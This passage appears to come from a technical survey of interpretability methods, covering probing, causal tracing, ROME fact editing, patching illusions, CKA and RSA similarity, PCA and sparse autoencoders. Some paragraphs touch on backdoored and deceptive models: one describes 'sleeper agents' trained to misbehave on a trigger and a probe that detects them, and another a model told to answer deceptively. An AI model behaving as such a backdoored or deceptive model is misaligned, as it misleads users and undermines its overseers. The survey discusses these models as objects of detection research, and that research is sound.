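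More strangely, tokens with low decoding accuracy could also change the answer. Experiments with more objects suggest that the probe was trained to decode the wrong quantity. When the researchers copied one object's token from an image of three objects into an image of one, the answer rose to 2 but never to 3. The token may have held a partial result that the network combined with others, which a probe trained to decode the total would miss. A network may therefore be using a component for the task even when probe accuracy is low. This qualifies Ravichander and colleagues' view that a negative probing result could be more meaningful than a positive one.

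Huang and Chang tested 20 pairs of images on one model. They called their explanation of how the count moves between tokens preliminary, but the mismatch doesn't depend on that explanation.

### A truth direction and its features

A probe can find a direction that affects behaviour without reliably identifying which parts of that direction matter. Tiwari and colleagues studied a direction that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open language model from Google. They told the model to answer deceptively when asked whether statements were true. Removing the direction from one layer changed the model's answer for 18.1 per cent of them.

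They then used a sparse autoencoder to split the layer's activity into 16,384 features, each with its own direction. They ablated several sets of 16 features:

- the 16 most closely aligned with the probe changed 6.8 per cent of answers
- 16 that ranked highly both for alignment and for their estimated influence on the answer changed 12.1 per cent
- 16 random features changed 0.7 per cent.

The probe's output is approximately the sum of each feature's activity multiplied by its alignment with the probe. A feature with alignment 0.9 and activity 0.1 contributes 0.09, while one with alignment 0.3 and activity 2 contributes 0.6. Ranking features by alignment alone puts the first one higher. When Tiwari and colleagues also took activity into account, the 16 features they selected changed 17.6 per cent of answers, nearly as many as removing the whole direction. The probe was therefore useful for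 finding features that mattered, but only when its weights were combined with the features' activity.

Low activity cannot be the whole explanation, because ablating the 16 best-aligned features shifted the probe's output about three times as much as ablating the second set did, yet changed fewer answers. Some features apparently affected the probe much more than they affected the model.

The result also leaves open what the direction does. In a test on 800 statements, ablating the second set of features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent. The features influence which answer the model gives, but the experiment does not show that the model uses them to determine whether a statement is true. The test also covered only one layer of one model, with one autoencoder.

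### Correct probes on wrong answers

Sometimes a probe gets the right answer when the model gets it wrong. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave language models a list matching names with one-word tasks, then distracting text and a question about one of the names. In one set of trials, the fully trained Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, chose the wrong task 272 times out of 400. A probe found the right task in 225 of those 272 cases.

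Ravulapalli and Chadha show that a model can choose the wrong answer even when its final scores contain enough information to identify the right one. A probe's success where the model fails therefore does not establish that the model had the answer and lost it at the last step. Suppose the correct answer Z is either 0 or 1, and the model gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of Z − 2. The second score is then −2 or −1, so the model always chooses answer 0. A probe that reads Z from the model's activity will be right every time the model is wrong, but Z can also be read from the scores, since −1 appears only when the correct answer is 1.

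One test for lost information compared a decoder trained on the model's final activity with another trained on the model's scores for the possible answers. The first decoder had no detectable advantage on the fully trained model's errors, but there were few training examples, so the test could have missed a real difference.

Pushing the model's activity towards the answer that the probe had read corrected 174 of 271 errors, while a random push of the same size corrected 21. Later layers can evidently respond to the probe's direction when a researcher strengthens it, but this doesn't show that they use it when nobody intervenes.

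### What a probe can establish

With suitable controls, a probe can show that a layer contains certain information and how easily a simple classifier can extract it. This is enough for some purposes. If a company wants to know whether a model's activity reveals the writer's sex, for example, the answer matters even if the model never uses that information. A probe can also suggest where to intervene.

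Detection is another use that does not require causation. Barez and colleagues describe work by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues computed a direction from the difference in the model's activity between contrasting answers, such as "yes" and "no" to the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" This direction separated triggered from untriggered prompts with a score above 99 per cent, on a measure where guessing scores 50. An alarm like this works as long as the signal reliably accompanies the behaviour. If the signal does not cause the behaviour, however, one could occur without the other in a new situation. Barez and colleagues advise against using probes alone to judge whether a model is safe.

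The best-known case of an intervention confirming a probe is Othello-GPT, a transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained to predict legal moves in Othello from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Their probes could read from its activity whether each square was empty, black or white. They then altered the activity so that the probes read a different piece on a chosen square. The network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced it. The network was therefore using the board state that the probes had found, or something very close to it.

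Li and colleagues needed probes with a hidden layer because linear ones did poorly at predicting whether a piece was black or white. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found in 2023 that linear probes worked very well if they predicted whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The earlier linear probes had failed because the network represented whose pieces they were rather than their colour. It predicts moves for both sides in turn, so this representation lets it treat every turn in the same way. Nanda and colleagues could also change its predicted moves by pushing its activity along the directions their probes had found.

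## Locating a function by stimulating, restoring or editing one place

When researchers pushed Othello-GPT's activity along a probe's direction, its moves changed. This kind of experiment alone doesn't show that the function sits at the place the researchers changed. The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes that inference as standard in neuroscience, where researchers stimulate or silence particular neurons, see a specific change in behaviour and hold those neurons responsible for it. The inference assumes that the function is in one place, and that a place that can change a behaviour is the place that normally produces it. But an intervention can also change a behaviour by acting on a place that doesn't normally produce it.

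### Causal tracing

Given the text "The Space Needle is in downtown", a good language model continues with "Seattle". Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing to find out where in the model such a fact comes from. They run the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the text normally and the researchers record its activity.
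2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but reset the activity at one token and one layer to its clean value, then let the model continue.

The rise in the probability of "Seattle" between the second and third runs measures how much restoring that one place undoes the effect of the noise. If the probability is 0.9 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.5 in the restored run, restoring the place recovers half of the lost probability.

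Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half. This peak was a new finding. Restoring the residual stream in the last layers at the end of the text also had a large effect, which was unsurprising because the model is about to give its answer there.

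Restoring the residual stream does not show which components produced its contents, so the researchers also restored MLP and attention outputs separately. At the last subject token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLP layers and only 1.6 for attention layers. They also restored the stream while keeping the later MLP layers at that token fixed at their corrupted outputs. Restoring the stream at the lowest layers then had no effect, while restoring it at higher layers kept most of its effect. Fixing the attention layers did not produce a similar result, so the answer apparently depends on something the middle MLP layers compute at that token.

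### From a peak to a memory

Earlier work had described MLP layers as memories that detect a pattern, called a key, and output an associated value. The last token of a name is also the first at which the model has processed the whole name, so it is a natural place to look something up. Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP layers retrieve facts about the subject, and that later attention layers copy the result to the end of the text.

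They tested this by rewriting facts in a single layer, using a method they called ROME. Let k be the activity of the layer's neurons at the subject's last token. The researchers search for a vector v that makes the model give a new answer, such as "Paris", when the layer outputs it. In its simplest form, ROME then replaces the layer's output matrix W with:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

For the input k, the second term adds v − Wk, so W′k = v. For an input at right angles to k, the second term is zero and the output stays the same. The full method also allows for correlations between neurons, so that the edit disturbs other facts less. On a standard test, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8 per cent of the time. The researchers took ROME's success as support for their account of where the model stores facts.

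But the formula gives W′k = v whatever W was before, so it works whether the layer held the old fact or nothing relevant. The edit succeeds if later layers respond to v, and Meng and colleagues chose v because those layers do. The researchers also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact. If so, a successful edit to one of them is poor evidence that the fact was there already.

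### Edits that succeed in the wrong layer

If ROME works by replacing a stored fact, it should work best where causal tracing locates the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, completes correctly. Tracing placed many of them outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and a related method edit.

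For each fact, the researchers edited nine layers, one at a time. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. An edit that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8 scores 0.75, because the probability rises by 0.6 out of a possible 0.8. They compared this score with the tracing effect at the same layer, which they measured by restoring five adjacent MLP layers at once.

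At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation was −0.13, so edits worked slightly less well on facts that tracing located there. At most other layers it was near zero. Layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

Part of the reason may be that ROME scored above 96 per cent on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and several other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all the combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance on average. That left more for tracing to explain, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the goal was to make the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject,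 the condition that causal tracing itself uses.

Hase and colleagues still think tracing measures where a model carries information about a fact, but this can differ from where a researcher can best override it. Suppose layer 5's contribution to the residual stream adds 3 to the logit of "Seattle" and layer 12's adds nothing relevant. An edit that makes layer 12 add 10 to the logit of "Paris" changes the answer, although layer 12 had no part in recalling the fact.

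### The best edit at a random place

A successful edit would still be evidence of localisation if edits elsewhere failed. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) examined a case that seemed to meet this condition. Kenneth Li and colleagues had made a language model more truthful by changing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. They trained a probe on each head to distinguish truthful from untruthful answers and chose the heads with the most accurate probes. They then added to each chosen head a vector pointing from its average activity on untruthful answers to its average on truthful ones.

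Wang and Veitch repeated this on the model Alpaca-7B and compared the chosen heads with 16 random sets of the same size. The chosen heads did much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and editing random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

The comparison is less fair than it looks, because the same activity determines both the choice of heads and the vectors. A head with a poor probe tends to get a noisy vector, so the edit may fail because of the vector rather than the head. Wang and Veitch therefore used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. They scored the model's answers for truthfulness and informativeness, since a model can avoid falsehoods by giving useless answers.

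The best edit to the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as an edit that could use every head in the model, but the best edits to random sets of heads were often just as good. Without that comparison, the first result would have looked like excellent evidence that truthfulness is located in the chosen heads. Of 24 random heads edited one at a time, 5 worked as well as the edit that could use every head, and none of those 5 had an accurate probe.

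These single-head edits were not entirely local, because the strength of each one depended on the outputs of all the heads in the same layer. The chosen heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which are scored by the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers. The study covered only one broad behaviour in one model, and a narrower function might be controllable from fewer places. It still shows that a control group of random places is not enough if the edit suits the chosen place better than the random ones.

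### A direction that works for the wrong reason

Researchers can also patch a single direction instead of a whole component, which ought to locate a feature more precisely. If a and b are a layer's activity on two inputs, and v is a direction of length 1, patching from b into a gives:

a′ = a + (v·b − v·a)v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can mislead with a network of three hidden units. For an input x, the units have activities (x, 0, x), and the output is:

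output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second can affect the output but is dormant, meaning it has the same value on every input. The third carries x to the output. The table shows what happens when we run the network on input 1 and patch in activity from input 5.

| Direction patched | Activity after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
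| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Sum of first and second | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

Patching the sum of the first two units changes the output exactly as patching the third does, although neither of the first two carries x to the output when the network runs normally. The two inputs differ along the sum only because the first unit varies, but the patch spreads that difference over both units. This changes the second unit, which in turn changes the output.

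Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 small, using the name task from the study of backup heads. The heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name do so mainly by signalling its position. An MLP layer between these heads and the name movers contributes little to the task. The layer has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 coordinates, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neurons' activity cannot affect anything downstream.

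The researchers ran distributed alignment search on this MLP layer and on the residual stream just after it. This method trains a direction so that patching it changes the model's answer in the desired way. The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names. At 100 per cent, the two names have equal logits on average, and above that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

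| What the researchers patched | MLP layer (%) | Residual stream (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| The whole component | −8 | 123.6 |

In the MLP layer, the disconnected part of the direction is the part that cannot affect the layer's output, and removing it eliminated most of the patch's effect. Patching the whole layer even slightly favored the correct name. In the residual stream, the effect survived when the researchers removed the part of the direction that the name movers do not read.

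Makelov and colleagues also found an MLP direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones. A direction that has an effect in a layer with random weights is not evidence of what the layer learned.

The same mechanism could explain why ROME can edit facts in layers that do not seem to store them. The researchers could closely approximate ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL by changing activity along one direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the edits almost completely failed. They did not count this as a fault in ROME, since an editing method is supposed to change the model, but it means that a successful edit does not show that the layer had stored the fact.

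### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defend distributed alignment search, which several of them helped to develop. They reject the word "illusion" because a network's activity normally varies partly along directions that the next layer ignores. Even a genuine representation may lie partly along those directions, and removing that part may weaken the patch.

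Their example is the third unit in the toy network. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the remainder raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5. By this test, the direction that Makelov and colleagues regard as genuine would be an illusion too.

This result depends on the remainder's length, which is only about 0.45, whereas the patching formula requires a direction of length 1. Rescaling the remainder to length 1 raises the output to 5. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would strengthen their objection, but it actually weakens it. Even with rescaling, the test can't distinguish the misleading direction from the genuine one in this network. Only one line in the space of the network's activity affects the output, so the misleading direction leaves the same remainder and also passes.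 Makelov and colleagues had already called the distinction between the toy network's directions artificial, because rotating the axes can make the misleading direction look like the genuine one.

The evidence from GPT-2 small therefore matters more. Wu and colleagues point out that patching the MLP direction switched the model's answer only 4.2 per cent of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They also object to measuring the logit difference, because it can roughly halve without changing the model's answer, as when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share a signal, so one that shifts the difference by nearly half is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

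Wu and colleagues also criticised a separate experiment in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. A direction trained this way may only make the model repeat the other fact's answer. This objection doesn't apply to the name task, where Makelov and colleagues tested the direction on new names and sentence patterns.

When Wu and colleagues ran the name task, patching a learned direction produced the intended answer about 70 per cent of the time in the residual stream and 4 per cent in the MLP layer. Both groups agree that GPT-2 small does not represent the name's position in the MLP layer. They still disagree about whether the partial effect of patching there is an illusion or a fact about the network's geometry, and whether removing the disconnected part is a fair test. For locating a function, the result with random weights favours Makelov and colleagues.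 They recommend searching in the residual stream, which carries everything that passes between layers at a given token, and checking more than a direction's effect on the output.

### Language areas in language models

Brain-imaging researchers often locate a person's language areas with a functional localiser, a short test that compares responses to sentences with responses to similar but meaningless material. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) applied this method to 18 language models, selecting the units that responded more to real sentences than to lists of random words.

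Ablating the selected units severely impaired the models on language tasks, while ablating random units did not. According to EPFL, the Swiss university where some of the researchers work, fewer than 100 neurons were extremely relevant. AlKhamissi and colleagues also selected units using tests for demanding mental tasks and for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think. The results were less consistent, with ablation affecting the corresponding benchmarks in some models but not in others.

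*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) offered a different explanation of the main result. It argued that the localiser may have picked out outlier neurons, whose activity is unusually large, and that setting these to zero can harm a model whatever they represent. If a unit's activity is normally 100 and rises to 102 on sentences, setting it to zero changes its activity by about fifty times the difference that led to its selection. Random units are a poor control for this because a random sample usually contains few or no outliers. The paper also pointed out that ablating a set of units can harm a task even if the set leaves out some units the task needs, and self-repair can hide some of those left out.

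*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) found that language models use the same units for different types of grammatical agreement between words.

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for units specific to Chinese or English in 17 models. It ranked units by multiplying each unit's activity by the estimated effect of slightly changing that activity, then ablated the highest-ranked ones. Ablating the Chinese units hurt Chinese more than English in every model, but ablating the English units did not reliably hurt English more than Chinese. Other importance measures gave different results for which language was localised and how cleanly. The only finding that held across the measures was that most models had some language-specific units that a localiser could find.

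## Similarity analysis and dimensionality reduction that track variance, not computation

Researchers who expect a function to involve many units often use similarity analysis or dimensionality reduction to summarise a whole layer. Large differences in activity dominate both kinds of summary. Researchers who infer a layer's function from either one therefore assume that the activity that varies most also matters most to its computation.

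### From tables of distances to a single score

To compare two systems with representational similarity analysis (RSA), a researcher makes a table for each system, listing the distance between the activity patterns that every pair of stimuli produces, and then correlates the two tables. With 92 pictures, each table covers 4,186 pairs. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, say the table captures which distinctions between stimuli a system emphasises.

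In 2008 Kriegeskorte and colleagues used RSA to compare brain scans from people with recordings from single cells in monkeys. The tables of differences between response patterns matched closely across the two species. In both, the patterns for living and non-living things differed more from each other than the patterns for, say, human bodies and human faces did.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced centred kernel alignment (CKA) as a way to compare layers of artificial networks. Let X be a matrix with a row for each input and a column for each unit in one layer, and let Y be the same for the other layer. After subtracting each column's average, the linear version is:

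CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator equals the dot product of two tables, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which list how similar each pair of inputs is in each layer. CKA is therefore closely related to RSA. It ranges from 0 to 1 and stays the same if we rotate a layer's activity or multiply all of it by one number.

Canonical correlation analysis, the older alternative, ignores how much each direction varies. Kornblith and colleagues took variance into account partly because a measure that ignores every invertible linear change to the activity generally cannot distinguish between layers that have at least as many units as there are inputs. They also found that networks trained from different random starting weights developed similar large principal components, the directions of greatest variance, so the amount of variance seemed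 to be a real property of what the networks had learned.

The formula gives large components a great deal of influence. Suppose a layer has two units with activities 3a and b, where a and b are independent features that equal 1 or −1 equally often. The first unit has a variance of 9 and the second a variance of 1. If we compare the layer with a copy whose second unit is always zero, CKA is:

81 / (√82 × 9) = 0.994

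The copy has lost b completely, but the score has hardly changed. If the copy loses a instead, the score is 0.11. A later layer could still use both features equally by giving b three times the weight of a. Frances Ding, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Jacob Steinhardt (2021) found that CKA was also insensitive to the removal of low-variance components in real networks, even when probes became significantly less accurate without them.

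### Changing the score but not the function

CKA scores can also change while a network's outputs stay the same. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) took a network that classified CIFAR-10 photographs with 85.9 per cent accuracy and calculated CKA for every pair of its layers. Researchers often display these scores as a coloured grid and use it to compare architectures. Davari and colleagues retrained the network to keep its outputs the same while changing the grid.

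| Target for the grid | Accuracy afterwards (%) |
|---|---|
| First and last layers as similar as possible | 85.4 |
| All layers as similar as possible | 85.5 |
| All layers as dissimilar as possible | 85.4 |
| A picture of a Christmas tree, goblin, carrot, bow and arrow, or sword | 85.3 to 85.7 |

A non-linear version of CKA was also easy to manipulate, although making all the layers dissimilar then lowered accuracy to 84.3 per cent.

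In the network with similar layers, retraining had pushed a group of images from a single class far away from the rest. Davari and colleagues had already worked out why this would be effective. Suppose we compare a layer's activity on n inputs with a copy in which one input's activity, x, has moved a distance c. As c grows without limit, CKA tends to:

1/(n − 1) × (‖x‖² / average ‖x‖²) × √d

Here d is an estimate of how many dimensions the original activity occupies. With 10,000 images, an x of typical length and a d of 25, the limit is about 0.0005, even though only one image has moved. That image has to move a long way to have this effect. Moving a whole class is more efficient. In one test, Davari and colleagues did this without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA fell to about zero, while a single linear classifier still sorted both versions with over 90 per cent accuracy.

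Davari and colleagues made these changes deliberately, and they acknowledge that some may not arise in many applications. But dominant inputs have misled researchers in ordinary networks too. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) used CKA to compare networks of different sizes and found a large block of very similar late layers in the biggest ones. Later work traced the block to a few dominant images. Davari and colleagues could also make the CKA grids of networks two, four and five times the normal width look almost like a normal network's, while changing accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points.

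A high CKA score can also be misleading. Davari and colleagues compared a normally trained network with one that had memorised random labels and an untrained one. The CKA scores between the networks' early layers were fairly high, but the filters looked very different and were not equally useful for classification.

### A network that relies on one pixel

Even when two systems really arrange stimuli the same way, they may be responding to different features. Suppose one system responds only to how shiny an object is and another only to its shape. Both may place balloons near light bulbs and far from dogs, so their similarity tables would match even though the systems have no feature in common.

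In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) trained one network on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and another on copies with a single added pixel, whose position depended on the class. They chose the ten positions so that the distances between them closely followed the distances between classes in the first network. The second network classified images perfectly with the pixel and at about chance without it, so it relied on the pixel alone.

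On images with the pixel, the RSA score between the two networks was close to the score for two normally trained networks. This match came from the pixels' positions, because the score was much lower when the researchers chose positions unrelated to the first network's distances, even though the second network depended on the pixel just as heavily.

Dujmović and colleagues then compared networks with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques. A network that relied on a 5-by-5-pixel patch matched the recordings as closely as a network trained on the ordinary images did.

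To address the objection that nobody arranges pixels this way in a real dataset, the researchers ran another experiment in which they placed the pixels by category, without using brain data. Pixels for living things were closer to each other than to those for non-living things, and pixels for faces were closer to each other than to those for bodies. A network that relied on these pixels matched human brain responses as well as a network trained on the ordinary pictures. Real categories have a similar hierarchy. Dogs resemble cats more than they resemble aeroplanes in shape, colour and texture, so systems that use different properties could easily produce similar tables. The experiments don't establish that this explains any published match between networks and brains. Establishing that would require finding the features responsible for the match.

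### Easy features take up more room

If variance measured importance, two features that a network uses equally should take up similar amounts of it. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested this with a small network that received 32 binary inputs and had to report two features:

- easy = A
- hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

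The easy feature is the value of one input. The hard feature is 1 when one or three of four other inputs are 1. Each feature determined one output, and the trained network's outputs were perfectly accurate on new inputs. The researchers then measured the share of variance in the last hidden layer that each feature could predict.

The easy feature accounted for far more of the variance. In a plot of the layer's first two principal components, the inputs formed two clusters that depended entirely on the easy feature. Someone who saw only this plot could reasonably conclude that the network computed nothing else. The easy feature's variance also kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while performance on the hard feature was improving fastest.

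The gap arose partly because the network learned the easy feature first. When the researchers trained it on the hard feature before adding the easy one, the gap narrowed but did not close. A network can also build a hard feature in several ways. For instance, it can compute "X or Y but not both" from "X or Y" and "X and Y", or from "X without Y" and "Y without X". The researchers therefore counted all the variance they could predict from the 16 possible combinations of W, X, Y and Z. With the hard feature trained first, the gap then disappeared, because some of the seemingly missing variance had been in the simpler features used to compute the hard one.

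Lampinen and colleagues found similar biases in language and vision tasks. Features that were more common in the training data tended to take up more variance, as did features that a transformer had to output earlier. The size of the bias depended on the architecture and training algorithm, and some combinations reversed it, so researchers cannot apply a standard correction. A follow-up, *Representation biases* (2025), cites evidence of similar biases in larger models trained on more natural data.

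### Smooth curves from a random walk

Principal components can also suggest structure where there is none. To visualise training, researchers recorded all of a network's weights at many points and plotted them along the first two components. Those two components captured most of the variance, which made training look like a simple path through a space with millions of dimensions.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what the same plot would look like for a random walk, in which every step is random and independent of the others. For a long walk with many more dimensions than steps, the share of variance on component k is:

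6 / (π²k²)

The first component explains 61 per cent of the variance, the second 15 per cent and the third 7 per cent, even though the walk has no preferred direction.

This happens because two positions close together in time share nearly all of their earlier steps. Slow changes therefore dominate the variance, and quick ones contribute little. At step t of n, the position along component k is proportional to:

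(1/k) × cos(πkt/n)

The first component follows cos θ, moving once from one end to the other, while the second follows cos 2θ, moving from one end to the other and back. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the results closely matched the predicted curves.

They then examined the training of a 50-layer image network and a simple linear model. In both, the distribution of variance resembled that of a random walk with drift (a steady push in one direction). Training reduces the network's errors, so it is not random, but a smooth curve and a few large components are poor evidence that it follows a simple path. Better evidence would require showing that the real path differs from a random walk of the same length.

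The result is about weights over time, but the same mathematics applies to any random walk, where each state equals the previous one plus independent noise. That could include activity in a recurrent network, which carries its state from one step to the next, but not a layer's responses to an unordered set of photographs. If a strong pull returns the walk to its centre after every step, the variance spreads much more evenly across principal components.

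### Simplified models on unfamiliar data

A researcher can check a low-dimensional summary of a network's activity by substituting it for the original activity and seeing whether the network still gives the same answers. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) showed in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* that this check can mislead if it uses only data like the training set. They trained transformers on tasks such as completing code and handling strings of nested brackets, then simplified the models' internal activity with dimensionality reduction or clustering. The simplified versions matched the originals more closely on data like the training set than on data that differed from it systematically.

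On the new data, the simplified version sometimes failed where the original succeeded, and sometimes did better than the original. Both are errors if the simplified version is supposed to explain what the original does.

The choice of data can determine which directions dimensionality reduction keeps. Suppose one direction tracks the fifth level of nested brackets, and very few training strings nest that deeply. The direction barely varies across the training data, so dimensionality reduction discards it with almost no loss of accuracy on that data. The simplified model then fails on deeply nested strings, where the original model would have used that direction.

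### Stronger tests of similarity

CKA remains useful for matching layers. Kornblith and colleagues used it to identify corresponding layers in networks with different starting weights or widths, where earlier measures failed. Similarity measures can also help in studying training. Barrett and colleagues describe how Maithra Raghu and others (2017) used a form of canonical correlation analysis to show that early layers settle before later ones, and then saved computation by freezing the early layers partway through training.

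Low-dimensional structure can also matter to a system's function, but showing this requires an intervention. Barrett and colleagues describe an experiment by Sadtler and colleagues (2014) in which animals controlled a device through electrodes in the brain. When the researchers changed how the device translated brain activity into movement, the animals could adapt only if the required activity patterns stayed within the existing low-dimensional structure. This suggests that the structure limited what the animals could learn and was not just a by-product of correlations in the data.

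Davari and colleagues recommend using several similarity measures and interpreting each result according to the kind of similarity it captures. One method they suggest, orthogonal Procrustes, rotates one layer's activity to match another's as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance. In the earlier example, deleting b leaves a squared distance of 1 per input, a tenth of the layer's total variance. The loss is easier to see from this result than from a CKA of 0.994, although variance still determines the size of the distance.

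*Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (2025) proposes a new version of CKA that first approximates the manifold, the curved, lower-dimensional surface on which high-dimensional data may lie. Even a more robust score would not show which features produced a match. *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* (2024) argues that RSA has a related problem, because different similarity measures identify different mechanisms as shared by networks and brains, and nothing in the method determines which of them matters for recognising objects.

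Changing the stimuli can help more than changing the similarity score. Dujmović and colleagues recommend comparing systems on a wider range of datasets and using images on which rival explanations make different predictions. For example, if one explanation is shape and another is shininess, a researcher could include shiny dogs and matt balloons. In a 2024 workshop paper, Dujmović and colleagues again called for theoretically motivated changes to images. Dipani and Ratan Murty needed images beyond the standard selectivity test to tell the networks' face units from the brain's face regions.

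## Sparse coding as a way to recover a network's features

Dimensionality reduction finds at most as many directions as a layer has units, so it cannot list all the features of a layer in superposition. Sparse coding can list them by assuming that only a few are active at any moment. Researchers also had an unusually good argument that it would suit neural networks.

### From image patches to language models

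In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a dictionary on patches of natural photographs, so that each patch was roughly a sum of a few dictionary elements. The learned elements resembled the edges that simple cells in the visual cortex respond to. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes this as discovering superposition in visual data under a different name.

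Signal processing added compressed sensing, a theory of when sparse descriptions can be recovered. If we record only 100 weighted sums of a list of 1,000 numbers, infinitely many other lists would give the same sums. The central result of compressed sensing is that if few enough of the original numbers are non-zero and the weights are suitable, the original list is the sparsest one that fits. A layer in superposition looks like the same problem, with features as the numbers in the list and units as the sums.

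In compressed sensing the engineer knows the weights, but nobody knows in advance which directions a network uses for its features, so the researcher has to learn the dictionary and the sparse descriptions together. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) note in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that mathematicians already knew that this problem is computationally hard and that it lacks a unique solution unless fairly strong conditions hold.

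Olshausen himself co-wrote a 2021 paper that applied dictionary learning to transformers. In 2023 Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, and Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, used sparse autoencoders to do the same job. For a layer's activity h, a sparse autoencoder computes:

z = ReLU(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

Each column of D is one direction in the dictionary, and z lists how strongly each direction is active. The dictionary often has 16 to 64 times as many directions as the layer has units. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise:

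loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

Many papers call the entries of z "features", but the neutral term "latents" is safer because the entries may not match the network's features.

The first term of the loss, the reconstruction error, can be small only if the layer's activity is close to a sum of fixed directions, so it relies on the hypothesis that features are directions. It also gives most weight to whatever is large or frequent in the activity, much as principal components do. The second term penalizes active latents, with weight λ, and relies on few features being active at once. Among dictionaries that reconstruct the activity equally well, it favors the sparsest, which is correct only if the sparsest description is the true one. Newer designs called TopK autoencoders replace the penalty with a rule that keeps only the k most active latents.

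### What sparse autoencoders found

The method works when its assumptions hold. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) built artificial activity from four features that occurred independently, and an autoencoder with four latents recovered all four perfectly. Heap and colleagues recovered the features behind their artificial data almost perfectly when the penalty's weight was in the right range.

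The results on language models were encouraging too. The 2023 studies found latents for DNA sequences and legal terminology in small transformers, and researchers soon trained autoencoders on much larger models, including GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Altering some latents also changed a model's behavior. When Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic amplified a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in 2024, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. In a more systematic test, researchers take a sentence about Paris and replace some of its latents' values with those for Tokyo. A good edit changes the model's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan, but leaves French as its answer about the language Parisians speak. The test score averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at preserving the others. Korznikov and colleagues report scores of about 0.72 to 0.74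 for ordinary autoencoders.

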